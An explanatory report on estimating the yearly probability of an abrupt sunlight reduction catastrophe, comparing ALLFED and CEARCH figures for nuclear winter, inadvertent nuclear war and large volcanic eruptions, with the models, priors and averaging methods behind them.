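# The annual probability of an abrupt sunlight reduction catastrophe

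## What counts as an abrupt loss of sunlight, and what the yearly figure measures

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS) is an event that sharply cuts the sunlight reaching the ground worldwide for years. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, takes "abrupt" to mean within weeks to months. Ordinary climate change takes decades. A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid or comet impact could cause an ASRS. Each would push fine particles into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. Rain forms below that height, so it does not wash the particles out quickly, and winds carry them around the globe. The ground cools, rainfall declines and harvests shrink in many countries at once.

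The modern food system has never faced an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), so anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for one needs an estimate of its annual probability, the chance that it happens in a given year. Most estimates come from two organisations. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a non-profit that researches how to feed people after such events. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies where charitable money does the most good, made a separate estimate in 2023 and 2024. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and much of the difference comes from counting different events.

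### Soot, sulfate and dust

In a nuclear war, the threat to sunlight is soot from firestorms in burning cities. Because soot is black, it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot upward. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, describe smoke from a war between the United States and Russia persisting in the stratosphere for more than a decade. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, put the worst of the darkness at 5 to 10 years. David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, and this paper is the source of the ALLFED figures discussed here.

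Volcanic eruptions dim the sun by releasing sulfur dioxide, which turns into a haze of fine acid droplets that scatter sunlight back to space (Jehn, *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*). The usual measure of an eruption, the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), is a poor guide to the cooling because it tracks the volume of material thrown out, with each step up about ten times larger, whereas the climate responds to the sulfur. A commenter on CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* made this point and added that a VEI 7 eruption could cool the globe by 2 to 3°C for about 5 to 10 years. That estimate is at the high end. After the VEI 7 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in April 1815, the cooling peaked in 1816. In a climate reconstruction by Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, it had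 weakened by about a third at inland sites by 1818.

An asteroid or comet impact would throw up dust and ash, start fires that add soot, and release sulfates if it struck sulfur-rich rock. An impact winter has no single duration because coarse dust falls out quickly, the finest grains can stay up far longer, and soot and sulfates linger much as they would after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, respectively.

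### From trigger to hunger

To get from any of these events to a death toll, an analyst has to multiply along a chain: the chance of the trigger, the amount of material that reaches the stratosphere, the cooling it causes, the harvest lost to that cooling, and the hunger that follows. For a yearly probability the chain can stop earlier. If an analyst cares about cooling of at least *c* degrees, the figure is approximately

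p(c) = λ₁ × P₁(cooling ≥ c) + λ₂ × P₂(cooling ≥ c) + …

where each λ is the yearly chance of one kind of trigger and each P is the chance that the trigger, once it has happened, cools the land that much. Raising *c* leaves every λ alone and shrinks every P.

Small errors compound along such a chain. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post adapted from the 2024 CEARCH report, splits the soot step alone into four factors: how much fuel the target area holds, how much of it becomes soot, how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how much rains out early. If an analyst's pessimism raises the soot estimate by 50% at each factor, the final estimate is about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). The US National Academies also warn, in their report on the environmental effects of nuclear war, that uncertainty accumulates over the whole pathway.

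Estimates of how cooling affects harvests usually come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues. They used climate, crop and fishery models to simulate six nuclear wars that put between 5 and 150 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* infers from their curves that 1.5°C of cooling over land means almost 10% fewer calories. In the simulations, crop calories fall by up to half with 47 Tg of soot, and by around 90% three to four years after a war between the United States and Russia that produces 150 Tg.

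A newer study of maize alone, *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found losses of 7% at 5 Tg and 80% at 150 Tg, with recovery taking 7 to 12 years. These losses are close to Xia's for the small war and somewhat smaller for the large one, but the maize study cautions that a shortage of suitable seed could make the real losses worse. Much of this research relies on the same few climate simulations, so agreement between crop models does not test the earlier links in the chain. Applying the curve to volcanoes is also an extrapolation, because Xia and colleagues modelled soot, and most eruptions cool the climate for a shorter time.

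Whether a lost harvest leads to hunger depends more on how people respond than on the crops themselves. World food stocks would last just under a year if production stopped, and only about six months in Africa and parts of Asia, according to *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026). When they have to, farmers can also divert livestock feed to people, as they did in both world wars. Only 55% of the world's crop calories reach people directly, and much of the rest goes to livestock.

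In Xia's results, the number of people without food depends heavily on how food is shared and used. If countries shared food evenly after the 5 Tg war, there would be enough for everyone even with livestock herds kept as they are. With the same harvest but no international trade, and half of the livestock grain going to people, 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. Even at 47 Tg everyone could eat if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted no food at home and shared equally across borders, but this would be hard for governments to arrange during a catastrophe.

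In milder cases, much of the harm comes from higher food prices. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that the world could absorb a 10% loss of food output by cutting waste, animal feed and biofuels. They still expect the poor to go hungry because they could not afford food, and they cite an earlier estimate, on which Denkenberger also worked, of 500 million deaths from a loss of that size. In its reply to CEARCH, ALLFED estimates that prices rise by around 7% for every 1% of lost output. Export bans raise prices further for countries that must import grain. Famine can also follow a modest crop failure. South Sudan's 2017 harvest was 8.3% below trend, but 100,000 people faced starvation because parties to the civil war withheld food aid.

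CEARCH and ALLFED agree on most of this mechanism but differ on the remedy. CEARCH favours persuading governments to keep trade open, redirect feed and reduce waste. ALLFED puts more weight on research into resilient foods, such as seaweed or sugar made from wood, which can be produced with little sunlight or in a colder climate. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the 150 Tg winter and concluded that resilient foods and continued trade together could potentially feed the whole world. The same loss of sunlight could therefore kill billions of people or comparatively few, which is a good reason to keep the probability of the event separate from its death toll.

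### Where the line falls

Analysts estimate the probability of different stages in the sequence of events. ALLFED's best-known figure is the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could trigger a loss of sunlight. CEARCH's figure is the chance of a given amount of cooling. ALLFED also has a category that depends on the harvest, whatever the cause.

That category is one of three bands. Denkenberger and colleagues classify agricultural losses by order of magnitude, with 100% as total collapse and 10% as the next step down. They set the boundaries between bands at geometric means. The geometric mean of 10% and 100% is about 32%, which they round to 30%, and that of 1% and 10% is about 3%. Losses below 3% are common, and the food system absorbs them. A loss of 3% to 30%, which they label a "10% shortfall", would be greater than any disruption in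 the past half century. Above 30%, they see a significant chance that civilisation collapses.

The lower boundary of ALLFED's middle band does not fit the historical record. Jehn and colleagues compared world crop calories with their trend for every year from 1961 to 2023 and found a shortfall of more than 3% in about one year in ten. The largest, just over 5.5%, came in 1988, when drought cut US production by 29%. Read literally, the band includes occasional bad harvests, so its yearly probability should be near 10%, although the label "10% shortfall" suggests something much rarer. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* uses a different threshold and concerns events that could cut global calories by 5%, a loss that has happened once since 1961.

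The middle band also covers events that don't reduce sunlight, including crop diseases, pests and simultaneous droughts in several farming regions, so its probability cannot be used as the probability of an ASRS.

CEARCH sets its threshold at an average cooling of at least 1°C over land and estimates the chance of reaching it at about 1 in 400 a year. On Xia's curve, 1°C of cooling reduces calories by less than 10%. The threshold is therefore in the lower part of ALLFED's middle band, far below the 30% loss at which ALLFED starts to worry about collapse. Two people who agree on every physical fact could still report very different risks if one counts all cooling above 1°C and the other counts only catastrophes that destroy most of the harvest.

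CEARCH's own estimates show most clearly how much the yearly figure depends on which events count. Its 2023 interim report used a yearly probability of 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, which is a tenth of the 2024 figure. The interim report treated VEI 7 eruptions as mild food shortfalls, in which rationing and redirected animal feed could in theory feed everyone. It attributed over 95% of the threat to nuclear winter, the years of cooling caused by soot from burning cities. In 2024 volcanoes became the main source of risk, while the nuclear part changed little. It was about 0.00024 a year in 2023, and the 1.9% per century in *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* works out at about 0.00019 a year. Nearly all of the tenfold rise came from including eruptions that the earlier report had excluded as survivable.

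Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, propose calling a food failure catastrophic when shortages overwhelm the capacity of governments and businesses to respond. This definition sets no percentage threshold. It comes closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to turn into a yearly probability, because the analyst must first predict how governments will behave.

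Tambora, the largest eruption in recorded history, is close enough to CEARCH's threshold that whether it counts depends on the temperature record used. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that land cooled by 1.9°C in 1816, the "year without a summer", which is well above the threshold. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* treats the eruption as comparable to 1°C of cooling, right at the threshold. The reconstruction by Wilson and colleagues gives only about 0.6°C for 1816, which is below it. However, that figure is an average over points 1,000 km inland at the latitudes of 30 large islands, not a global land average, so it does not contradict the other estimates outright.

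The eruption contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China, but its effects were uneven. Of the 12 large islands for which Wilson and colleagues found evidence on food production, eight had poor harvests or higher food prices, while Java and the three Japanese islands in the sample had neither. Great Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland definitely suffered food insecurity. The share of the world's food that was lost is unknown because yield records from the time are too sparse. Xia's curve would put the loss from 1.9°C of cooling somewhat above 10%, inside ALLFED's middle band, but this estimate applies a modern crop model to the farms of 1816.

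Denkenberger and colleagues cite a study in which a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, caused about 1.5°C of cooling, and they list such a war among the causes of a 10% shortfall. If the war produced 5 Tg of soot, the cooling would also exceed CEARCH's threshold, but a rival model gives 0.2 Tg, which would hardly change the climate. CEARCH leaves the war out of its nuclear estimate either way, because it counts only wars of at least 100 detonations that involve the United States or Russia. Yet most of the experts its researcher spoke to saw India and Pakistan as one of the main threats of a 100-weapon exchange. ALLFED's figure for full-scale war also excludes such a war. Both groups' nuclear figures therefore omit a plausible route to an ASRS and are to that extent too low.

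### From one year to a century

If the yearly chance is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For CEARCH's 1 in 400 (*p* = 0.0025), the chance over a century is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 22%, which CEARCH rounds to 20%. Multiplying *p* by 100 would give 25%, which is too high because it counts a century with two events twice.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that each year is independent of the others. This is reasonable for large eruptions, because ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica preserve a long record of them and human activity does not alter their rate.

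The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, can change within a decade, as arsenals, alliances and leaders change. Wilson and colleagues note that older estimates of the risk may be too low since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The true rate is also unknown, and each year without a nuclear war is some evidence that it is low. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore lower their war probability as such years accumulate. In the E model, a version of their calculation that uses the researcher Anders Sandberg's inputs, the rate in 2022 follows a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. Its parameters are 1 and 142, so its average is 1/143, or 0.7% a year. After 50 more years without a nuclear war, the average would be 1/193, or about 0.5%.

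The difference becomes large over long periods. If the chance of nuclear war is held constant at 0.7% a year, the chance of war within a century is 50%. If the calculation includes uncertainty about the yearly chance, the result is 100/242, or 41%. Most of CEARCH's 1 in 400 comes from volcanoes, so the simple formula introduces little error there. A century figure for nuclear war needs more care, and it can't be more reliable than the yearly estimate it is based on.

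## Nuclear war: how likely it is each year, and how often it would cool the climate

The yearly chance that nuclear war causes an ASRS is the chance of a nuclear war that year multiplied by the chance that such a war cools the climate enough to qualify as an ASRS. ALLFED's estimate of the yearly chance of war is about eight times CEARCH's. CEARCH explicitly estimates the chance that a war would cool the climate this much, while ALLFED's 2022 calculation estimates the war's long-term damage without a separate estimate for cooling.

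### False alarms and quiet years

One of ALLFED's two war rates starts from *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because its leaders wrongly believed they were under attack. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could produce an accident. Engineers use the same method for nuclear power plants.

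The tree follows the American warning procedure. When one sensor system, such as a satellite, picks up something that looks like a missile, officers hold a conference to check it. Between 1977 and 1983 this happened 43 to 255 times a year. If a second kind of sensor, such as radar, confirms the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. There were either none or two of these a year. They brief the president only if they have high confidence in the warning. The president then has up to half an hour to decide, or almost no time if the missile seems to come from a submarine near the coast. Past false alarms came from weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time.

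Each kind of false alarm *i* has a yearly rate xᵢ, and it leads to a launch only if every later safeguard fails, with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is therefore

x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

The alarm rates come from records, but nobody has seen the last safeguards fail. For a step that has held *n* times out of *n*, Barrett and colleagues use a rule that gives an average failure probability of 1/(*n* + 2), or 10% after eight successes. This rule pushes the estimate up when *n* is small. Halving the number of false alarms also does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer alarms provide less evidence that the safeguards work. The danger rises in a crisis, when a single unresolved signal could reach the president. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the most likely value for the chance of a US–Russian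 crisis is 2% a year, counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years.

The mean result is 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean drops to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges more than any single value. Wilson and colleagues cite two similar published figures for inadvertent war, 1% and 0.3% to 3%.

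The upper part of Barrett's range is hard to square with history. At 7% a year, 47 years would pass without a war only about 3% of the time. At 2% they would do so 39% of the time. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore treat Barrett's result as a prior, a starting belief that they revise in the light of evidence. They fit a beta distribution to the 90% range and get Beta(0.61, 30.19). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), which here is 2%, and each year without a war adds 1 to *b*. The warning system dates from about 1975, so by 2022 there had been 47 such years:

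Beta(0.61, 30.19) → Beta(0.61, 77.19), with mean 0.61/77.8 ≈ 0.78%

The paper prints 0.76%, perhaps because it also cuts off the most extreme values. This is the war rate in the S model.

The update probably counts some evidence twice, since Barrett's failure probabilities already draw on the alarms in that period that led to no launch. If so, 0.78% is somewhat too low for inadvertent war. It underestimates the probability of full-scale nuclear war from any cause even more, because it leaves out deliberate first strikes, accidental explosions and any war with China. Denkenberger and colleagues excluded these to avoid overstating the value of resilient foods.

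The E model does not use the fault tree. According to the paper, the model's distribution, Beta(1, 142), follows from a "maximum entropy prior" and the 77 years without nuclear war since 1945. If that means the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every yearly rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the arithmetic is wrong. Updating that prior on 77 years without nuclear war gives Beta(1, 78), whose mean is 1/79, or about 1.3%, whereas the mean of Beta(1, 142) is about 0.7%. To end at Beta(1, 142), the calculation would have to start from Beta(1, 65).

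Sandberg probably adjusted the figure by hand. In an earlier version of the model, he started from a uniform prior, which gave 1.4%, and lowered that to 0.7%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice when there is no prior information, and it would have given 0.64% without any adjustment. The historical record is too short to settle whether 0.6% or 1.3% is more accurate, so the choice of prior alone can change the estimated war rate by a factor of two.

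### What forecasters say

CEARCH instead pooled the views of experts and forecasters, and arrived at 0.10% a year for a large-scale war. It gave about 20% of the weight to Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, whose figure was 0.30% for at least 100 detonations. It gave another 2% to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, and most of the rest to individual estimates.

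ALLFED objected that Metaculus deserved more weight because it combines many people's opinions, and that CEARCH had ignored peer-reviewed risk estimates of up to 1% a year. Stan Pinsent, the CEARCH researcher behind the estimate, replied that the Metaculus figure also covers wars that do not involve the United States or Russia, such as one between India and Pakistan. For the two figures to agree, such wars would have to make up two thirds of the Metaculus risk. The views of the experts Pinsent interviewed are weak evidence for so large a share.

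ALLFED's 1% has a similar problem. Vasco Grilo, who has published his own analysis of nuclear famine, pointed out in the same discussion that it is the probability of a launch, and a launch need not lead to 100 detonations. ALLFED argues for taking inadvertent war seriously because it could be more destructive than deliberate war. A country that believes it is under attack would assume the enemy's silos are already empty and aim at critical infrastructure. ALLFED also noted that the tournament counted only wars that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, a much stricter test than 100 detonations. But the tournament has a weight of only 2%, so it hardly affects CEARCH's result.

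| Estimate | Event counted | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 2% (median 0.9%) |
| S model | Inadvertent US–Russian war, revised for 47 quiet years | 0.78% |
| E model | Full-scale US–Russian war | 0.7% |
| Metaculus, as CEARCH cites it | At least 100 detonations, any countries | 0.30% |
| CEARCH | At least 100 detonations, involving the US or Russia | 0.10% |

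All of these figures date from 2024 or earlier. Definitions cannot explain all the differences between them, because the narrowest definitions do not have the lowest probabilities. Estimates based on fault trees or on the number of years without nuclear war are higher than CEARCH's estimate, which pools opinions.

### How much soot would burning cities produce?

How often a nuclear war would cool the climate depends mainly on soot. Researchers have tested their models on the same hypothetical war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. A 2007 study by Toon and colleagues estimated 5 Tg of soot, while Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated 0.2 Tg. CEARCH reduced the lower figure to 0.0044 Tg, arguing that only a fraction of the soot would reach the stratosphere. The highest estimate is more than 1,000 times the lowest.

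ALLFED thought the reduction too severe. Grilo defended a large cut by citing an estimate that ALLFED's Denkenberger had made elsewhere, that only about 2% of burning material becomes soot. The Los Alamos simulation turns all the carbon in the burnt fuel into soot, which its creators call an upper bound. This difference alone would justify dividing by 47, and 0.2 Tg divided by 47 is almost exactly CEARCH's figure. The cut is therefore defensible, although for a different reason than CEARCH's.

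Much of the dispute concerns firestorms, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, sending up a tall column of smoke. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. The first Los Alamos simulation produced no firestorm, which critics took as a sign that the model was wrong. The laboratory then simulated areas with much more fuel. The simulation with the densest fuel clearly produced a firestorm, with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but by Grilo's calculation only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere in the first 40 minutes, much the same share as in the first simulation.

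A later finding casts doubt on that 6%. Zhang's *How can nuclear plumes reach the stratosphere* describes a 2022 study by Tarshish and Romps, which found that smoke needs condensing water vapour to rise high enough to alter the climate. As moist air rises and cools, its vapour condenses and releases heat, which keeps the plume rising. Los Alamos had left out this heat, so the finding weakens its case about how high smoke would rise, but it doesn't address how much soot a modern city would produce. Moisture can also bring rain, which removes soot.

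A team at Lawrence Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, has also simulated the climate after such a war. But it took its 5 Tg from the earlier studies, so its results do not independently support that amount.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an outside review requested by the US Congress, contains no modelling of its own and gives no probability of cooling. The committee identified fires and emissions as one of the most uncertain parts of the chain from nuclear war to its environmental effects. It found that researchers know too little about how much fuel cities hold, how rubble burns and how much soot the fires emit. It also found that most current models of rising smoke cannot represent moisture properly, and it called the removal of particles by rain a major unknown. The committee recommended that research groups compare their models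 in a coordinated way.

The committee was more definite about the size of the war. It considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases. This supports CEARCH's complaint that much of the literature starts from pessimistic assumptions, but it doesn't support a soot figure as low as 0.0044 Tg.

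### Averaging experts who disagree

Someone who needs a probability now has to combine these views somehow, and the method can matter as much as the evidence. For its 2023 interim report, CEARCH had three estimates of the chance that a large-scale war causes a nuclear winter: 60%, 8.96% and 0.0355%. It fitted a beta distribution to them and used the mean, 20.2%, which is close to the simple average:

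(60% + 8.96% + 0.0355%) / 3 ≈ 23%

In a comment on the CEARCH report, Grilo argued for using the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), so the three estimates have odds of 1.5, 0.098 and 0.000355. The cube root of their product is about 0.037, which corresponds to a probability of 0.037/1.037, or 3.6%.

Grilo's main argument was that low estimates barely affect a simple average. Suppose seven forecasters give 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to 0.00001%. Their average is 1.6%, which is 159 times the middle forecast. He added that geometric methods had done better on Metaculus's past questions, and that Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, had used a geometric method when its members disagreed widely about nuclear risk. But Samotsvety first dropped the highest and lowest forecasts. With only three estimates, that would leave just the middle one,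 8.96%.

Pinsent agreed in general, and CEARCH had already made the geometric mean its default. But here CEARCH had only three estimates, two of them its own, and one was more than a hundred times smaller than the others. Some experts think nuclear winter would almost inevitably follow a large war, so Pinsent felt an answer of only 2% would be "unjustifiably confident".

Grilo's method is fragile with so few estimates. If the lowest had been ten times higher, at 0.355%, the result would have doubled to 7.5%, while the simple average would barely have changed. The choice of method also depends on what the estimates represent. If three people are making rough guesses at the same quantity, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible way to combine them. If they hold rival theories and one is right, the overall probability is an average weighted by how credible each theory is. A one-third chance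 that the 60% theory is correct would then add 20 percentage points to the overall probability by itself. The firestorm dispute looks more like a disagreement between rival theories, which favours Pinsent's approach, although the evidence doesn't show that the three deserve equal weight.

Grilo also complained that CEARCH had never defined nuclear winter precisely, and this may matter more than the averaging. He calculated, based on soot, that famine would kill 4.4% of humanity on average after a large war, while CEARCH's inputs implied 6.2%. These estimates are close, even though he and CEARCH disagreed more than fivefold on the chance of "nuclear winter".

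### CEARCH's model of cooling

In 2024 Pinsent replaced the three opinions with a model that estimates cooling in degrees. It starts with a lognormal distribution for the soot from the 100 small weapons, with a 5th percentile of 0.0044 Tg, a median of about 0.15 Tg and a 95th percentile of 5 Tg. Pinsent then allows for the larger weapons of the major powers, 13 to 30 of which would make as much soot as the 100 small ones. In the model, on average, 30% of detonations hit cities and the rest hit military targets, where firestorms are much less likely. A curve based on Xia's climate simulations converts the soot into cooling.

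About 20% of large-scale wars in the model cool the land by at least 1°C, and 1% cool it by at least 4°C. The 1% figure is uncertain because Pinsent also gives 4°C as the top of a 90% range, which would put the chance of exceeding it at about 5%.

ALLFED expects more detonations than Pinsent does. Land-based missiles and bombers are vulnerable to attack, so each side in a major war would have a reason to use them before losing them. One expert told Pinsent that a large-scale war had an 80–90% chance of exceeding 1,000 detonations, while another gave more weight to wars with hundreds. When Pinsent reran the model with only wars of more than 1,000 detonations, the 75th percentile of cooling rose from 0.66°C to 1.24°C. The rise is modest partly because the cities with the most to burn tend to be hit early, so later detonations add less soot.

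The soot assumption has a much larger effect. When Pinsent raised the bottom of the range to 0.5 Tg, a tenth of Toon's estimate, the 75th percentile rose to 3°C. A reader who rejects the Los Alamos result because of the missing moisture should therefore put the chance of serious cooling far above CEARCH's headline figure. Pinsent accepts that the key question is whether modern cities would burn in firestorms, but found no fair way to weigh the two possibilities. The middle of the distribution is a compromise in which firestorms are possible but fairly rare, and neither laboratory's model directly supports it.

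### Multiplying the two factors

Multiplying CEARCH's figures gives about a 0.02% chance per year of cooling of at least 1°C. ALLFED has no equivalent estimate, but Denkenberger once estimated a 20% chance that a full-scale war would destroy nearly all crops where they now grow, rising to about half if the attackers aimed to kill as many people as possible. His 20% is for a far worse event than CEARCH's 20%.

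| Assumptions | P(war) | P(cooling if war) | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEARCH, at least 1°C | 0.10% | 20% | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| CEARCH, at least 4°C | 0.10% | 1% | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
| S model's war rate, near-total crop loss | 0.78% | 20% | 0.16%, or about 1 in 640 |
| S model's war rate, if every war brought nuclear winter | 0.78% | 100% | 0.78%, or about 1 in 130 |

ALLFED's war rate would imply a much higher risk, even with CEARCH's low soot estimates. In Pinsent's rerun, more than a quarter of wars with over 1,000 detonations cool the land by at least 1°C. Multiplying that share by ALLFED's rate of 0.78% a year gives an annual risk of at least 0.2%, ten times CEARCH's result.

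ALLFED's estimate of a 0.7% to 0.8% annual chance of full-scale nuclear war equals the chance of an ASRS only if every such war causes one, which Denkenberger and colleagues do not explicitly assume. In the S model, they multiply the war rate by survey answers about how much a full-scale war would reduce humanity's long-term potential. Those answers already reflect each respondent's view of nuclear winter.

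## Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and the combined yearly figure

Unlike nuclear wars, large eruptions are frequent enough to count. An eruption on the scale of Tambora happens once or twice in a thousand years and leaves traces in ice and rock. The evidence for the volcanic part of the ASRS risk is therefore firmer than the evidence for the nuclear part, although counting eruptions is much easier than working out how much each one cooled the climate.

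### Counting eruptions in ice and rock

After a large eruption, sulfuric acid falls on Greenland and Antarctica, and later snow buries it. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, searched three ice cores from each region for layers with far more sulfate than the years around them. Ice flow thins deep layers, in Greenland to as little as a tenth of their original thickness, so the researchers had to correct for the thinning. Any error in that correction also distorts the estimated strength of the eruption. They then matched the cores from the two regions, because sulfate at both poles at the same time means the eruption's haze spread around the globe.

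Lin and colleagues studied a 51,000-year period, ending 9,000 years ago, in which 85 eruptions left sulfate at both poles. They estimate that 69 eruptions released more sulfur than Tambora, or one every 740 years. Volcanologists usually quote a slightly higher rate from this research, 1.6 per 1,000 years, or one every 625 years. That is a 15% chance per century, often rounded to one in six. Of two earlier ice-core studies, one found a higher rate, with five eruptions in the past 2,500 years that matched or exceeded Tambora, and the other found a lower rate of about one larger eruption per millennium since the last ice age.

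Volcanologists describe the 1.6 as the rate for eruptions of magnitude 7 and above, but it comes from ice cores, which record sulfur rather than eruption size. The count therefore includes smaller eruptions that are rich in sulfur and leaves out huge ones with little sulfur. This makes it more useful for estimating sunlight reduction, which depends more on sulfur than on eruption size.

Geologists measure an eruption's size from the ash and rock it leaves behind. Its magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. A magnitude 7 eruption therefore ejects 100 billion tonnes of material, and a magnitude 8 eruption, or supereruption, ejects ten times as much. These steps roughly match those of the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI).

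Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, started with 1,379 known eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Many older eruptions are missing from the database, so the researchers plotted the running total for each size against time. If the true rate is constant, the line should be straight, so a bend shows where the record becomes incomplete. They discarded everything older than the bend, which left roughly the past 2,000 years for most sizes and the full 100,000 years for the largest. They then divided the number of eruptions of each size by the number of years to get a rate, and fitted a smooth curve through the rates.

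One estimate is that an eruption of magnitude 7 or more happens every 1,200 years, with a 95% range of 680 to 2,100 years. That is about half as often as ice cores suggest. Sulfur-rich eruptions below magnitude 7 may explain part of the gap, and geologists may also have underestimated some large eruptions. They raised their estimate for the ancient eruption of Santorini in Greece from magnitude 7.1 to 7.3 after including the deposits inside its crater.

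Rougier and colleagues estimate that a magnitude 8 eruption occurs once every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Older work estimated that supereruptions were much rarer. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004) lists 42 in the past 36 million years, and its rates correspond to one every 45,000 to 714,000 years. Over such a long period, erosion and burial hide many deposits, which makes supereruptions look rarer than they are. The 2004 study also used only the largest eruptions, whereas Rougier and colleagues included smaller, more common ones to fit their magnitude-frequency curve.

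The shorter interval of 17,000 years relies on a smooth curve that implies about twelve eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5. Only four are known, so around eight more would have to be undiscovered. If supereruptions have different causes from smaller eruptions, the curve need not be smooth and the interval may be too short.

### Why sulfur and latitude matter more than size

According to Jehn and colleagues, volcanic cooling depends mainly on the amount of sulfur, the latitude, the season and whether eruptions come in clusters. Most ash soon falls out of the air, while the sulfur haze remains. Toba and Rinjani, both in Indonesia, probably released broadly similar amounts of sulfur, although Toba's eruption about 74,000 years ago threw out more than 100 times as much material as Rinjani's in 1257. The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga was the most intense ever recorded with modern instruments.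 Its plume rose 55 km, but much of its ash and gas went into the ocean.

Winds carry sulfur from a tropical eruption into both hemispheres, while haze from a high-latitude eruption stays mostly in the hemisphere where the eruption occurred. An eruption in the far north can therefore concentrate its cooling on the hemisphere that grows most of the world's food. A commenter on CEARCH's 2023 report pointed out that two VEI 6 eruptions close together in time can cool the climate by about 2°C, as happened in the sixth century. A count of magnitude 7 eruptions would not include such an event.

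There may also be a limit to how much any eruption can cool the planet. More sulfur in the stratosphere makes the droplets grow larger, and large droplets scatter less light per tonne and fall out sooner. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?* (McGraw et al., 2024) found that climate models disagree about supereruptions mainly because nobody knows how large the droplets would become. It concludes that, across the range of plausible sizes, eruptions may be unable to cool the globe by more than 1.5°C, however much sulfur they release.

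### CEARCH's volcanic model

Volcanologists usually forecast the size of eruptions, so CEARCH's Stan Pinsent built his own model of cooling. His first source was a 2015 reconstruction of temperatures over the past 1,500 years by Markus Stoffel and colleagues, based on tree rings and ice cores. Reading from a graph, Pinsent estimated that cooling of at least 1°C happens every 150 years, at least 1.5°C every 500 years and at least 2°C every 3,000 years. His second source was Rougier's set of eruption rates, which he converted into cooling with a separate model.

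For each source, Pinsent combined an exponential curve and a power law by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities at each level of cooling. This gave an annual probability of about 1 in 500 for cooling of at least 1°C over land.

The geometric mean hides a large disagreement. If the temperature record gives 1 in 150, the eruption rates must give about 1 in 1,700 for the combined figure to be 1 in 500:

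√(1/150 × 1/1,700) ≈ 1/500

A simple average of the same two numbers is about 1 in 275. The volcanic figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, even for the milder events, where the evidence is best.

For larger events, the model extrapolates from events of 1 to 2°C. The intervals Pinsent read from the graph imply that one in 20 events that reach 1°C also reaches 2°C. An exponential curve through those two points divides the number of events by 20 again for each further degree, so one in 8,000 reaches 4°C. A power law divides it by 20 for each doubling, so one in 400 does. Both curves fit the 1°C and 2°C points, but they differ by a factor of 20 at 4°C. Even the 2°C point is uncertain, because a 1,500-year record is too short to establish that an event happens every 3,000 years.

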